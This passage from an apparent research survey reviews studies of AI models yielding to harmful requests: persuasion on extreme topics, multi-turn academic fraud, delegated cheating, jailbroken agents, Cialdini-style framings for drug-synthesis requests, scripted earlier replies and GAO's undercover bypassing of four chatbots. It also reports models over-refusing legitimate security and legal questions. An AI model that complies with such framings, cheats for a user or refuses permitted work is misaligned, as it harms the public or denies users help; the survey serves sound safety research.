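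On those 100 clearly harmful statements, GPT-4o tried to persuade the user 59 times. When the researchers changed the task so that the user asked for help carrying out the same acts, GPT-4o refused every time. The researchers believe companies have trained models to refuse help with most crimes but have largely overlooked incitement. This would be a case of what Wei and colleagues called mismatched generalization, in which safety training covers fewer kinds of text than the model can write.

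The two tasks also differed in where the request appeared. The persuasion instruction came in the system prompt, which outranks the user, while the direct request came from the user, and this may explain some of the gap. Both versions described the exchange as research, but only the persuasion instructions urged the model to try hard. APE is therefore a slightly less plain test than its summary, "just ask them", implies.

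The scoring was reasonably reliable. Three researchers labelled a sample of messages, and the automated judge agreed with their majority label 84% of the time, or 77% on the harmful topics. When other models served as the judge and the simulated user, GPT-4o's attempt rate ranged from 56% to 74%. The exact rate is therefore uncertain, but GPT-4o tried to persuade on a majority of the harmful statements under every combination.

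Other models varied widely. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Claude 4 Sonnet and the small Llama model refused nearly all the harmful topics. Claude 4 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro attempted persuasion on around 30% of them, and GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash did so on most. Neither a model's size nor its maker reliably predicted whether it would refuse, since Claude 4 Opus attempted persuasion more often than Claude 4 Sonnet, a smaller model from the same company.

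In February 2026, the same team repeated the test on newer models in *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026). GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 almost never attempted persuasion on the clearly harmful statements. Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost all of them, compared with 35% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. When the researchers removed the research label and the urging from the instructions, Gemini 3 Pro's rate fell, but it still attempted persuasion on 75%.

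Gemini 3 Pro's result depended heavily on how much reasoning the model did before answering. Its attempt rate was about 90% at the low setting and about 25% at the high one, so "almost all" applies only to the low setting. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 stayed near zero whatever the setting. In the court-record test, reasoning lowered compliance for Gemini 2.5 Flash but raised it for Qwen-3 in the US cases, so it can't be treated as a safeguard in its own right.

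*Frontier LLMs Attempt to Persuade into Harmful Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2025), the team's first post about APE, reports that the researchers had told Google about the extreme cases. Google began work on them, and the latest version of Gemini 2.5 was soon at least 50 points less willing than earlier versions. Gemini 3 Pro then reversed the gain, although the smaller Gemini 3 Flash did better. The researchers found no steady trend across a year of Gemini Pro releases. A good result for one version is thus weak evidence about the next, even when the company knows about the problem and has fixed it before.

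Google's safety report on Gemini 3 Pro also found that the model had a greater tendency to manipulate, but Google saw no evidence that this made it more effective at manipulation. Kowal and colleagues point out that the average success rate had risen sharply, though there were too few data points to establish a difference. Neither Google's tests nor APE can show how many real people such messages would persuade.

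### Academic fraud, asked once and asked again

Scientific American's *Hey ChatGPT, write me a fictional paper*, reprinted from *Nature*'s news pages in March 2026, describes a test of 13 models on requests for help with academic fraud. Alexander Alemi, an Anthropic researcher working in a personal capacity, devised the test with Paul Ginsparg, a Cornell physicist who founded a large online repository of research papers. Submissions to the repository had surged, and the two wanted to know how easily a chatbot could produce unsuitable ones.

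Fraud of this kind is often misconduct rather than a crime. Biagioli and Lippman explain in *Metrics and the New Ecologies of Academic Misconduct* that the US federal definition of research misconduct covers fabrication, falsification and plagiarism. A researcher who makes up results will usually answer to a university or a journal. Some of the requests went further. In one, the user wanted to ruin a competitor's reputation by submitting worthless papers in that person's name, which could well break the law somewhere.

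The prompts fell into five classes, from an amateur's pet theory of gravity to open requests for fraud. When the user asked only once, GPT-5 refused or redirected every request. The researchers then let the simulated user continue with simple replies, such as asking to hear more. Over several turns, every model helped with at least some of the requests, either by doing the work or by giving information that would help the user do it.

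The prompts used no flattery or disguise, so this is still ordinary prompting. Most tests send a single message, while real users can keep talking, so these tests may underestimate how much help a casually persistent person would get. But the five classes included harmless curiosity, and a model that kept chatting to an amateur physicist wasn't necessarily doing anything wrong.

Claude models resisted repeated requests best, and Grok and early GPT models did worst. This ranking warrants some caution because an Anthropic employee helped conceive the test, and Anthropic's own Claude Code did most of the design and ran it. A language model judged the responses, and the results had not been peer reviewed. Anthropic ran a similar test itself, counting only replies that contained material someone could use fraudulently. It reported a rate of about 1% for Claude Opus 4.6 and over 30% for Grok-3.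 This stricter standard is easier to interpret, but Anthropic was evaluating its own model against a competitor's.

### Handing the cheating to a machine

In all the tests described so far, researchers or their software wrote the requests. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) asked members of the public to write them in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, published in *Nature*. The machine also had to do the dishonest thing itself, as the user's agent.

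The first experiments used a standard test of honesty. A participant sees ten rolls of a die and reports the numbers, earning one cent for each point, so a complete cheat reports ten sixes. In the delegated version, 390 people wrote instructions for a human or machine agent to do the reporting. Another 975 people acted as the human agents and had a financial incentive to follow the instructions they received. The machine agents were GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3.

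When the instructions called for full cheating, Llama complied 79% of the time and the other three models 98% of the time. Many of the human agents reported the rolls honestly, even though it cost them money. The difference remained when the researchers swapped the instructions meant for people with those meant for machines, so it wasn't simply that people had written more persuasive instructions for the machines.

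A second task came closer to a crime. Participants earned money by sorting numbers, then declared their income and paid a 35% tax that went to the Red Cross. Declaring nothing counted as full cheating. The machines followed only about 60% of the fully dishonest instructions, perhaps because tax evasion is a more familiar wrong than misreporting a die roll. Human agents followed about 25% to 40% of such instructions across the two tasks.

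The researchers then tried adding one of three warnings: a general reminder about honesty and harm, a specific reminder that misreporting was dishonest, or a flat prohibition on misreporting. They put each warning either in the system prompt or at the end of the user's instructions, which made six combinations. GPT-4 mostly stopped cheating on the die rolls under all six. The three newer models mostly kept cheating under five of them, and stopped only when the flat prohibition came at the end of the user's instructions.

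Warnings worked better in the tax task. Most warnings placed after the user's message led to mainly honest reports, except from Llama. The specific reminder in the system prompt had no significant effect. Köbis and colleagues found this discouraging, because a company can easily put one general warning in a system prompt but can't write a separate ban for every form of cheating and attach it to each user's message.

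The stakes were tiny, the models are old, and the results for each model rest on only 55 instructions to cheat fully on the die rolls and 76 on the tax. But many people wrote the instructions in their own words, so the high compliance doesn't depend on one researcher's phrasing. Because the agent's report was the dishonest act, the test measured effective help, at least within the rules of a small game.

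Two of the earlier experiments show a limit of plain-request tests. People who reported their own rolls were honest about 95% of the time. Among those who delegated to a simple program by giving it explicit rules, about 75% asked for honesty. When people could instead set a dial between accuracy and profit, only about 15% chose full accuracy. Many people who wouldn't spell out a dishonest instruction were content to set a goal and let the machine work out the rest, and a test made up of explicit requests doesn't capture that behavior.

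### Agents with tools

*AgentHarm* (Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues, 2024) was the standard early test of agents on openly criminal tasks. It came from a team at the UK AI Security Institute, the security company Gray Swan AI and several universities. It has 110 basic tasks across eleven categories, including fraud, cybercrime and harassment, and variations bring the total to 440. Each task takes several steps with tools such as a search engine or an email program. The tools are simulated and return prepared results, so no message reaches anybody.

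Andriushchenko and colleagues gave each run a harm score, with partial credit for each part of the task that the agent completed. They did this because a refusal rate alone can't distinguish an agent that completes the whole task from one that agrees and then fails. They ran the tasks as plain requests and again with a jailbreak, using one fixed jailbreak template for all the models.

| Model | Refusals, plain request | Harm score, plain request | Refusals, jailbreak | Harm score, jailbreak |
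|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 85.2% | 13.5% | 16.7% | 68.7% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 78.5% | 15.7% | 3.5% | 56.1% |
| GPT-4o | 48.9% | 48.4% | 13.6% | 72.7% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 1.1% | 82.2% | 0.0% | 80.5% |

The jailbreak added little for Mistral Large 2, which rarely refused even without it, but it made Claude 3.5 Sonnet much more likely to help. A single figure for how easily agents help criminals would have hidden this difference between models.

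Each criminal task also had a harmless version on the same subject, to show what the agent could do when it had no reason to refuse. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 82% on the harmless tasks and almost exactly the same on the jailbroken tasks that it didn't refuse, so the jailbreak hadn't made it less competent. The researchers still describe their scores as proxies for harm, because imitation tools make the tasks easier and less realistic than actual crimes, in which a forger, for example, might not reply to the agent's email.

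As in the delegation experiments, an added instruction helped some models more than others. A basic prompt encouraging refusal of harmful tasks cut GPT-4o's harm score on plain requests from 48.4% to 16.6%, but Mistral Large 2's fell only from 82.2% to 69.1%. The test was in English. It also allowed the user only one message, so it didn't cover the gentle persistence that had worked in the academic-fraud test.

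All those models are now out of date, and results from 2026 are more divided. *It Lied to a Doctor to Buy Poison Ingredients* (2026) gave criminal and harmful tasks to agents that operate a smartphone. Qwen3.5-Plus, a large model released for anyone to run, refused only 2.2% of them at the first step. Some agents refused only after starting a task, so counting just the first step understates how often agents refuse. But the open models almost never refused later either.

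Commercial phone agents did better on openly malicious tasks, such as threats and personal attacks, but most rarely reacted when a harmful aim lay behind an ordinary-looking action. GPT-5.4 at its medium setting was the exception. Nobody had built a prompt to fool a filter in these cases. The agent could read exactly what it had to do, but each step looked like an ordinary errand. OpenAI has the same difficulty with a scammer's polite invoice, except that the phone agent also carries out the errand.

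*The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (2026) describes a related test in which users gave instructions that were harmless in themselves, for tasks that still led towards harm. The open models that operate a computer directly went ahead without refusing in every category, while Claude models refused much more often. When a model ran inside an agent framework, software that plans the steps and passes them to the model, the system usually went ahead on about 95% of tasks or more, however well the model's developer had trained it to refuse. A task counted if the agent proceeded in any one of three attempts, which raises the figures. The figures also don't measure willingness to help a criminal, since the user never asked for anything criminal. But they suggest that the refusals a company measures in its chatbot may disappear once another company builds an agent around the same model.

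The newest models have the lowest rates. *SEAM* (2026) tested agents on computer tasks in which the harm emerges across several screens. At the low reasoning setting, Claude Opus 5.5 took the harmful action in none of its runs, and GPT-6.1 Sol did so in 3.6%. With more reasoning, GPT-6.1 Sol's rate fell to 0.2%, but it ran out of steps in 94.7% of the harmful tasks and 74.7% of the harmless ones, typically while cycling through the same few pages. Failing to finish a task doesn't show that an agent would refuse it, and the researchers don't treat the lower rate as evidence of greater safety. Claude Opus 5.5 left only 0.4% of its harmful tasks unfinished, so unfinished runs can't explain its zero rate.

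## Experiments that change only the framing

A plain-request test measures the compliance rate for one wording. To measure the effect of adding a few words, researchers keep the request the same and change only the text around it. The largest such experiment is the Wharton study, which Meincke and colleagues published in *PNAS* in May 2026. They asked three models for help making regulated drugs, with and without everyday persuasion. The models complied with 35.3% of requests without persuasion and 51.3% with it.

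### How the Wharton study worked

The researchers took their methods from Robert Cialdini, a psychologist and co-author of the study. His book *Influence* describes seven principles that make people more likely to say yes. Authority means that people defer to experts, and liking means that they help those who praise or resemble them. Reciprocity is the feeling of owing a favour in return. Scarcity makes people act because time or supply is short. Social proof is the habit of copying others, and unity is loyalty to a shared group, such as a family. Commitment is the wish to stay consistent, so someone who has agreed to a small request is more likely to agree to a larger one.

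The models were Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5 mini and Google's Gemini 3 Flash, all with reasoning switched on. The researchers took candidate substances for the requests from the US government's lists of controlled drugs and of chemicals used to make them. They tried every candidate on the models and dropped those that the models always refused or always helped with. They used six of the remaining substances, each from a different pharmacological category.

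Each principle had two prompts, one that applied it and a control of similar length, tone and context that did not. In the authority pair, for example, both prompts set the same short scene and ended with the same question, but a famous scientist was asking in one and a stranger in the other. Any difference in the answers should then come from the changed detail.

Three models, six substances and seven principles make 126 such comparisons. The researchers ran 500 conversations on each side of every comparison, or 126,000 in all. With 500 conversations, a measured rate near 50% is likely to be within about four percentage points of the true rate.

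Newer models often give part of an answer, so the researchers had another language model score replies on three levels: refusal, partial compliance (naming ingredients but withholding details such as quantities or temperatures), and full compliance. *Human psychology tricks can bypass AI safety guardrails* (Dolan, 2026) reports that people checked a random sample of 70 conversations. The correlation between the model's scores and those of two human raters was about 0.73, where 1 would be perfect. This is good agreement, but the model could still have scored a fair number of individual replies wrongly.

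Compliance rose for every principle. The odds ratios in the last column are calculated from the rounded rates:

| Principle | Control | With persuasion | Rise in points | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commitment | 47% | 83% | 36 | 5.5 |
| Unity | 23% | 45% | 22 | 2.7 |
| Social proof | 57% | 76% | 19 | 2.4 |
| Authority | 25% | 35% | 10 | 1.6 |
| Scarcity | 54% | 63% | 9 | 1.5 |
| Liking | 19% | 26% | 7 | 1.5 |
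| Reciprocity | 24% | 31% | 7 | 1.4 |

Each row combines 18,000 conversations across all three models and all six substances. All 21 combinations of model and principle showed a rise, and 19 of the rises were statistically significant, so chance is a poor explanation for the overall result. Commitment accounts for a third of the total rise, and without it the average rise falls from 16 points to about 12.

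### Did the odds more than double?

Persuasion nearly doubled the odds of compliance, though Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's online magazine, concluded that a persuasive prompt was enough to "more than double the odds." The odds are the share of conversations in which the model complied divided by the share in which it didn't. The two pooled rates the magazine gave put them at 0.55 without persuasion (35.3 to 64.7) and 1.05 with it (51.3 to 48.7), a ratio of about 1.9.

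Many readers will take "odds" to mean the chance of getting an answer, which rose by less than half, from 35.3% to 51.3%.

The magazine's claim could still be true of a typical matched comparison, because pooling tends to shrink an odds ratio. Suppose persuasion raises compliance from 10% to 25% for one drug and from 75% to 90% for another. The odds triple in both cases, but the pooled rate rises from 42.5% to 57.5%, which multiplies the odds by only 1.8. A matched analysis of the Wharton data might therefore find an odds ratio above two, though the two percentages in the article don't give one.

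In the article's most striking comparison, one of 126, Claude Haiku 4.5 helped with one substance in 6% of conversations when a stranger asked and in 66% when a relative did. Across all models and substances, the same change raised compliance from 23% to 45%.

### Persuasion compared with simply asking

Compliance in the controls ranged from 19% to 57%, even though every row used the same requests and no control applied its persuasion principle. Ordinary differences in wording, such as whether the prompt set a scene, were evidently enough to change compliance by almost 40 percentage points, more than twice the average effect of persuasion.

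In the researchers' published example, the commitment control was just the question. The rate for that control was 47%, higher than the rates for the persuasive prompts for liking, reciprocity, authority and unity, which ranged from 26% to 45%. Praise helped compared with a similar prompt without it, but asking the question without any framing would apparently have worked better.

This comparison is rougher than the ones the researchers designed, which compared each control only with its own partner. Those pairs isolate the effect of each principle very well, but a real user chooses between adding a framing and asking plainly, so the rougher comparison affects how the result applies to real users. On these figures, only commitment, social proof and scarcity worked better than asking plainly, and the scarcity prompts were written as computer data, which few ordinary users would think to do.

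### Borderline requests and smaller models

The researchers picked substances that the models sometimes gave help with and sometimes refused. This was sensible for testing whether persuasion has any effect, because a small effect wouldn't show up in requests that a model always refuses or always answers. But it means the 16-point rise applies to requests near the boundary of what the models refuse. It is weak evidence about a request for a nerve agent, which the models might refuse with or without a compliment.

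The same choice affects the starting rate. Models helped with 35.3% of the control requests partly because of how the researchers selected those requests, so the figure isn't an estimate of how often these models help people make drugs. Even within the selected group, the starting rates varied widely, with the highest for the chemical used as an ingredient for other drugs and the lowest for the opioid and the stimulant.

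Both pooled rates also include partial compliance. They count a reply that named some ingredients but withheld the quantities, even though the person asking would still have had much of the work to do. A fully compliant reply could also be wrong, for example by giving a precise but incorrect temperature, because the scale recorded how specific an answer was and not whether it was correct.

The researchers call the three models frontier models, but each was a smaller and cheaper member of its maker's range. Larger models may be more or less susceptible. The researchers wrote one pair of prompts per principle and varied the substance, so the 126,000 conversations give very precise results for only seven pairs of English prompts. They don't show how well another compliment or appeal to authority would work, so the researchers warn against reading the table as a ranking of the principles. Commitment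 came first, but a better-worded appeal to authority might have overtaken it.

### The 2025 pilot

The Wharton team had reported a much larger effect a year earlier. In *Call Me A Jerk*, Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4o mini, a small model without reasoning, on two requests, one for the harmless insult and one for help making a drug that Fortune (2025) noted was legal. Across 28,000 conversations, persuasion raised compliance from 33.3% to 72.0%. The claim that it more than doubled compliance is correct here, and the odds of compliance rose about fivefold.

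Meincke and colleagues think persuasion had a smaller effect in the main study because the newer models reason before answering and because the insult in the pilot was an easier request. The insult can't explain much of the difference, since persuasion in the pilot raised compliance by 39 points for the insult and 38 points for the drug. But the pilot's drug was a milder request than the controlled substances in the main study, and the researchers also changed the prompts and the scoring. The results are consistent with newer models resisting persuasion better, but they can't show how much of the drop from about 39 points to 16 is due to the models.

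The pilot had already shown how much the effect of persuasion depends on the request. Across 70,000 conversations with three other insults and two other drugs, the average gain fell to about 28 points. Commitment remained the most reliable principle, but the ranking of the others varied by request. In a small follow-up on GPT-4o, a larger model, persuasion helped in only about half the conversations. In the rest, the model either almost always complied without persuasion or almost never complied even with it. The later choice of borderline substances avoided this problem.

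The wording of the controls mattered even more than in the main study. Without any persuasion principle, GPT-4o mini answered the drug question in 0.7% of conversations under one control and in 99.9% under another. For the insult, compliance under the controls ranged from 2.1% to 90.4%. The 99.9% control belonged to the liking pair, so praise could hardly raise the rate, and this was the only one of the 14 comparisons without a significant rise.

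In the insult experiment's test of social proof, the persuasive prompt claimed that 92% of other models had complied with such a request, while the control put the figure at 8%. The model insulted the user 95.8% of the time with the higher figure and still did so 90.4% of the time with the lower one, which should have discouraged it if it were simply copying other models. Both prompts also said that the request was for a study and that the user didn't mind, and those details may explain most of the compliance.

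### When persuasion backfires

In an interview with Dolan, Meincke and his co-author Dan Shapiro said that "compliance rates plummet" when newer models detect a persuasion tactic. Some models' replies included an explicit statement that time pressure would not work. The researchers therefore had to make their prompts subtler, for example by hiding the time limit in a long list of dull technical details.

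The 16-point average therefore describes prompts that experienced researchers had refined after cruder ones failed. Someone trying flattery for the first time might raise compliance by less, or even lower it. This weakens the researchers' claim that such persuasion takes no special expertise, at least for newer models. All 21 effects were positive, so the experiment showed few signs of outright resistance, but it tested only the prompts the researchers settled on.

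Other researchers have found that claims of authority can make models refuse more often. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026) reports a test of four small models that an organisation can run on its own computers, in which questions about criminal matters were preceded by a claim of legal authority, such as being a lawyer or acting for a supreme court. Three of the models refused significantly more often, and on average claiming to act for a supreme court led to more refusals than claiming to be a lawyer. With two of the models, these polite claims led to more refusals than an explicit attempt to override the safeguards. The fourth model, Qwen 3, hardly ever refused.

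*Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) examined requests from people defending computer systems against attack. Some requests mentioned authorisation, for instance by saying that the work was part of an approved exercise, and models refused 21.8% of these. When the researchers removed such statements without changing the tasks, the refusal rate fell to 13.7%. Among requests that contained alarming technical terms, models refused half of those that also mentioned authorisation and 28.7% of the rest. The researchers suggest that models may treat a claim of authorisation as a sign of a jailbreak.

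In both studies, many users had a good reason to ask, so refusing was often wrong. The studies also differ from the Wharton experiment in how they presented authority. A user who claims to be entitled to an answer is asserting permission, which a famous scientist asking a question in an invented scene does not do. Whatever the reason, knowing that a prompt appeals to authority is not enough to predict whether it will make a model more or less willing to answer.

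### An earlier answer in the conversation

Commitment, which relies on what has already happened in the conversation, had the largest effect in both Wharton studies. Two later studies from 2026 looked at this more closely. *Same Request, Different Boundary* (Yang, Hong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model's apparent earlier decision on a request changes how it answers when the request is repeated.

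The researchers took 150 real questions about computer security from a public forum and sorted them into benign, ambiguous and high-risk groups of 50. An ambiguous question might describe a technique that both defenders and attackers use, without making clear whether the user had permission. They put each question to eight models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.6 Sol, in three ways. In one version, the question stood alone. In the other two, it followed two exchanges in which the model had apparently either refused or answered the same question.

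For the 50 ambiguous questions, the eight models gave full help in 75.3% of cases when asked directly. The rate fell to 57.8% after the refusals and rose to 81.0% after the acceptances. Partial help didn't count as full help, and neither did blocks by the provider's own filters, which the researchers recorded separately from the model's refusals. Seven of the eight models helped more after an acceptance than after a refusal. The exception was Claude Sonnet 4.6, which gave full help with 47 of the 50 questions when asked directly, 39 after a refusal and 35 after an acceptance.

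The researchers had written the model's earlier replies themselves. Someone using a programming interface can often do the same, because their program sends the whole conversation each time and can include any earlier replies they choose. A person using an ordinary chat window usually can't. If the model had really accepted the same request earlier, the user would also gain little by asking again, since they would already have the help. Real refusals are common in ordinary chats, so the drop from 75.3% to 57.8% is more likely to affect ordinary users.

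It is also the firmer result. When Yang and colleagues repeated part of the test with 20 requests, five models and three attempts each, compliance was 93.0% for direct requests, 74.3% after a refusal and 90.0% after an acceptance. The gap between refusal and acceptance remained, but an earlier acceptance no longer had an advantage over asking directly. As in the Wharton study, the measured benefit depends heavily on which condition it is compared with.

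An earlier exchange can affect compliance even when it concerns a different task. In another check with 20 questions, compliance was 42% after a refusal, 68% after the model had apparently helped with an unrelated password reset, and 77% after it had apparently answered the same question. Most of the difference therefore came from whether the conversation contained refusals or help, regardless of the task. After a refusal, 397 of 400 benign questions still got full help.

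The researchers also tried leading up to a request in stages: an explanation, a discussion of whether it would work, a limited demonstration and finally a request for another version. Across 75 questions from all three groups, compliance fell from 74.2% when the models were asked directly to 57.2% when the request came in stages. Six of the eight models helped less, while GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Terra helped more. In many of the new refusals, the models mentioned the earlier conversation, which suggests that seeing the whole task made it look more suspicious. But compliance with benign questions also fell, from 199 of 200 to 180, so the models weren't just getting better at spotting bad intentions.

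### Asking for too much first

People who want a favour sometimes start by asking for far more than they expect to get, which psychologists call the door-in-the-face technique. In 1975, Cialdini and colleagues found that agreement with a smaller request rose from 16.7% to 50.0% when people had first refused a larger one. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, tested the technique on nine models and, unlike Yang and colleagues, let each model write its own refusal.

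Each of the 60 questions asked for a negative opinion about a kind of institution, such as which one best fitted some criticism, rather than for illegal help. The larger request was for a full ranking, presented as objective fact, with abuse for anyone who disagreed. Jordan asked each smaller question under three conditions: on its own, after the larger request had been refused, and after a harmless factual question on the same subject. An answer counted as compliance only if two models from other companies both judged that it complied.

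| Model | Asked directly | After a harmless question | After a refused larger request | Change from asking directly, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 29.3% | 10.8% | 65.8% | +36.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5% | 0.3% | 32.3% | +25.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 20.3% | 4.7% | 37.0% | +16.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3.7% | 0.0% | 17.3% | +13.7 |
| GPT-5 mini | 46.0% | 11.5% | 51.2% | +5.2 (not significant) |
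| Gemini 3 Flash | 14.2% | 3.7% | 12.0% | −2.2 (not significant) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 58.8% | 41.0% | 43.3% | −15.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 29.8% | 0.3% | 13.8% | −16.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.7% | 0.7% | 1.7% | −23.0 |

The technique clearly helped on four of the nine models and hurt on three. Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were about equally willing when asked directly, but the technique changed their willingness in opposite directions. The average effect across all nine models would have been slightly positive, which doesn't describe any of them well. Size doesn't explain the pattern either, since the technique helped on some companies' largest models and hurt on others'.

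Asking a harmless question first lowered compliance on every model, by about 18 points on average. If Jordan had used that version as the baseline, the technique would have looked far more effective, and the conclusion would have changed for five of the nine models. This is a good reason to compare any framing with both the plain request and a matched control.

Jordan also tested whether refusing any request, even an unrelated one, would raise later compliance. An unrelated refusal raised it on Opus 5 and Opus 4.5 but significantly lowered it on five other models. On all nine models, compliance was higher after a related request was refused than after an unrelated one. Stepping down from a larger version of the same request therefore helps somewhat on every model, but on several it doesn't make up for the drop in compliance caused by having just refused something.

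The gains disappeared when Jordan used requests that six of the models had sometimes refused in public safety tests. No model complied significantly more often, and compliance by Opus 5 fell by 13.3 points. Most of these requests were for something usable, such as instructions, computer code or a message to send, whereas the original 60 asked only for a judgement. Jordan left openly harmful requests out of this part of the experiment, so those used ranged from harmless to controversial. The results give no sign that asking for too much first would help someone obtain criminal instructions.

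Both studies tested GPT-5 mini, and the effect depended heavily on the tactic. Jordan calculates that the Wharton commitment prompts raised its compliance from 32.7% to 65.8%, while the door-in-the-face requests had no significant effect. He also notes that the Wharton commitment prompts used a scripted earlier answer. In an ordinary chat, the user would first have to find a related request that the model would actually answer.

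### Why should persuasion work on a model?

Meincke and colleagues suspect that models pick up the effect from human writing and that human raters then reinforce it. In the pilot paper, they explain how the writing might have this effect for each principle. In books and online discussions, people who cite a title or credential often get agreement in the next line. People also often thank someone before making another request, which the other person grants, or mention a shared nationality before receiving a favour. A model that predicts likely text would then be more likely to reply helpfully after such cues. The researchers call the result "parahuman", meaning that the model behaves as if it had human motives without having them.

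This explanation fits several of the findings. Models from three companies responded in the expected direction to all seven principles, and the companies presumably train on much of the same human writing. Meincke and Shapiro also told Dolan that a model is more likely to do something if it is told that people in a survey recommended it, but that a survey of AIs has no effect. Human writing contains many examples of people following other people, and very few of people following a survey of AIs.

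None of these experiments tested the effect of the training text, which would require the expensive step of training similar models on different text and comparing them. The explanation also fits opposite results too easily. It can account for flattery working by saying the model learned from people who respond to flattery, or for flattery backfiring by saying it learned from people who see through it. A proper test would use the explanation to predict in advance which cue will work on which model.

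The researchers go further and suggest that the weakness lies below explicit reasoning, because persuasion still worked with reasoning switched on. But reasoning was on throughout the main study. To learn how much reasoning helps, they would have to run the same prompts on the same models with it on and off.

The framing may also change what the request plausibly means. A question about a drug is more likely to be innocent if it comes from an eminent chemist than from a stranger. Telling the model that students commonly work on a problem makes the problem sound like coursework, and asking an easier question first can do the same. The model may then be making a reasonable inference from false information, which is closer to false context than to persuasion on the four-step scale.

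*Measuring Pragmatic Influence in Large Language Model Instructions* (2026) raises a similar problem with earlier research. Many experimenters reworded the whole request, so the persuasion and the task changed together and nobody could tell which had caused the effect. The study instead leaves the task unchanged and puts a separate phrase in front of it. The Wharton researchers largely did this in their main study, since the question stayed the same within each pair. But even a separate phrase can carry information about who is asking and why, and matching prompts for length and tone doesn't remove it.

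The pattern across principles gives this alternative some support. Praise, a favour and a time limit give the model almost no information about whether a request is legitimate, and they raised compliance by only 7 to 9 points. Authority, social proof, unity and commitment raised it by 10 to 36 points, and most of those framings could make the request look more innocent. Unity fits less well, because a relative has no obvious claim to a drug recipe. Changed meaning also does not readily explain the smaller gains, since a favour does not alter the purpose of the request. Seven pairs of prompts are far too few to settle this, but social cues and changed meaning probably both contribute, with changed meaning accounting for much of the larger gains.

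Changing the content requested has a large effect on whether models answer. Jordan took 265 requests for usable content that models had sometimes refused and had a model rewrite them as requests for an explanation of the same subject. The models then answered 263 of them on every attempt. The rewritten requests were for less sensitive material that would have been less useful to anyone planning harm, so the rewording had not persuaded the models to provide what they had sometimes refused.

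For tactics that unfold over several messages, consistency is a simpler explanation than social pressure. Jordan suggests that a model tends to continue the policy of its previous reply. A model that has just refused to write instructions would then tend to refuse a shorter version too, but one that has refused to declare something an objective fact may still give a modest opinion, which the refusal didn't cover. This would also help to explain why the Wharton commitment prompts worked so well and why an apparent refusal lowered compliance in the tests by Yang and colleagues. It doesn't explain why compliance fell when the conversation led up to a request in helpful stages. Jordan found no mention of persuasion tactics in any of the 5,400 replies that followed a larger request, so he doubts that the tactics failed because models detected them. That evidence is limited, because a reply may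 leave out things that affected it.

*Do Influence Tactics Matter?* (2026), a study of how such tactics affect the code models write, interprets any effect more cautiously, as a statistical response to particular words and grammar and not as evidence that a model understands influence or can be persuaded as a person can. This interpretation is compatible with learning from human text, but it suggests that "parahuman" describes the output more than it explains it. It also fits the pilot's control prompts, where wording with no persuasive purpose changed the answer almost completely.

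The Wharton experiments recorded only the models' replies, which look the same under either account. Measurements inside a model might help to separate the two. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) reports that a model's internal activity represents how harmful a request is separately from whether to refuse it. Its prompts included persuasive rewordings. If a framing lowers the harmfulness signal, it has changed what the request appears to mean. If the signal stays high while the tendency to refuse falls, social pressure is the better explanation.

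## Undercover tests of public chatbots

In controlled experiments, researchers usually send prompts straight to a model through a programming interface. Undercover tests cover the whole product that customers use, which may add further safeguards and a web search. Investigators open accounts as any customer would, ask for help that the chatbot should refuse, and record the answers, so the company can't prepare. But they have much less control than in an experiment, often can't tell which safeguard stopped a request, and collect far fewer answers.

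Three such tests attracted wide coverage in 2026. GAO investigators planned simulated terrorist attacks, researchers posing as teenagers asked about shootings and bombings, and reporters asked for unlicensed casinos.

### Four chatbots and two simulated attacks

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, released on November 18, 2026, describes the most thorough of these tests. Senator Maggie Hassan, a New Hampshire Democrat, had asked how people could misuse commercially available AI. GAO normally reviews the work of government, and Kevin Walsh of GAO acknowledged in an interview reported by FedScoop that testing private products without their makers' knowledge was something of a departure.

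GAO chose ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok using survey and web-traffic data, according to MeriTalk (2026). It randomly assigned two platforms to a scenario involving an explosive device meant to cause mass casualties, and the other two to one involving an attack on the electrical grid meant to cause economic harm. Random assignment kept the investigators from matching a platform with the scenario it seemed most likely to fail, but it didn't make the platforms comparable, because one pair may have been given the easier task. GAO tested the consumer versions available that spring, which Homeland Security News Wire's *A Weak First Lock* (2026) lists as Claude 4, Grok 4, the GPT-5 series and Gemini 3 Flash.

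Every platform refused at first, according to the same article. Scripps News reports that both platforms in the explosives scenario later produced what the investigators wanted, and that one of the grid platforms first refused to help with obtaining materials, then helped. GAO says its investigators got around the safeguards on all four platforms with "common safeguard-bypassing techniques" and had usable information from each in less than 12 hours.

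Because GAO withheld its prompts, outsiders can't place the tests exactly on the four-step scale. In a letter to the agency, quoted in CBS News' *Senate AI hearings in works after platforms planned U.S. terror attack* (2026), Anthropic accepts that a determined tester could obtain harmful content by misrepresenting the purpose of a request, which would count as false context. According to Homeland Security News Wire, the investigators used the whole range of techniques described in GAO's report, from role-play and gradual escalation to encoded text, which is a covert jailbreak. This is the article's interpretation, since GAO also withheld its methods.

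By either description, the investigators went beyond ordinary prompting. Cybernews' *Government investigators got four AI chatbots to plan terror attacks in hours* (2026) says they posed as ordinary users, which describes their user accounts better than their methods. A typical user who asked once and gave up would probably have got only a refusal. Someone who looked for ways around the refusal might have got further, given that GAO calls the techniques common, but the tests don't show how many people would find one that worked or how long they would need.

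### How GAO checked the answers

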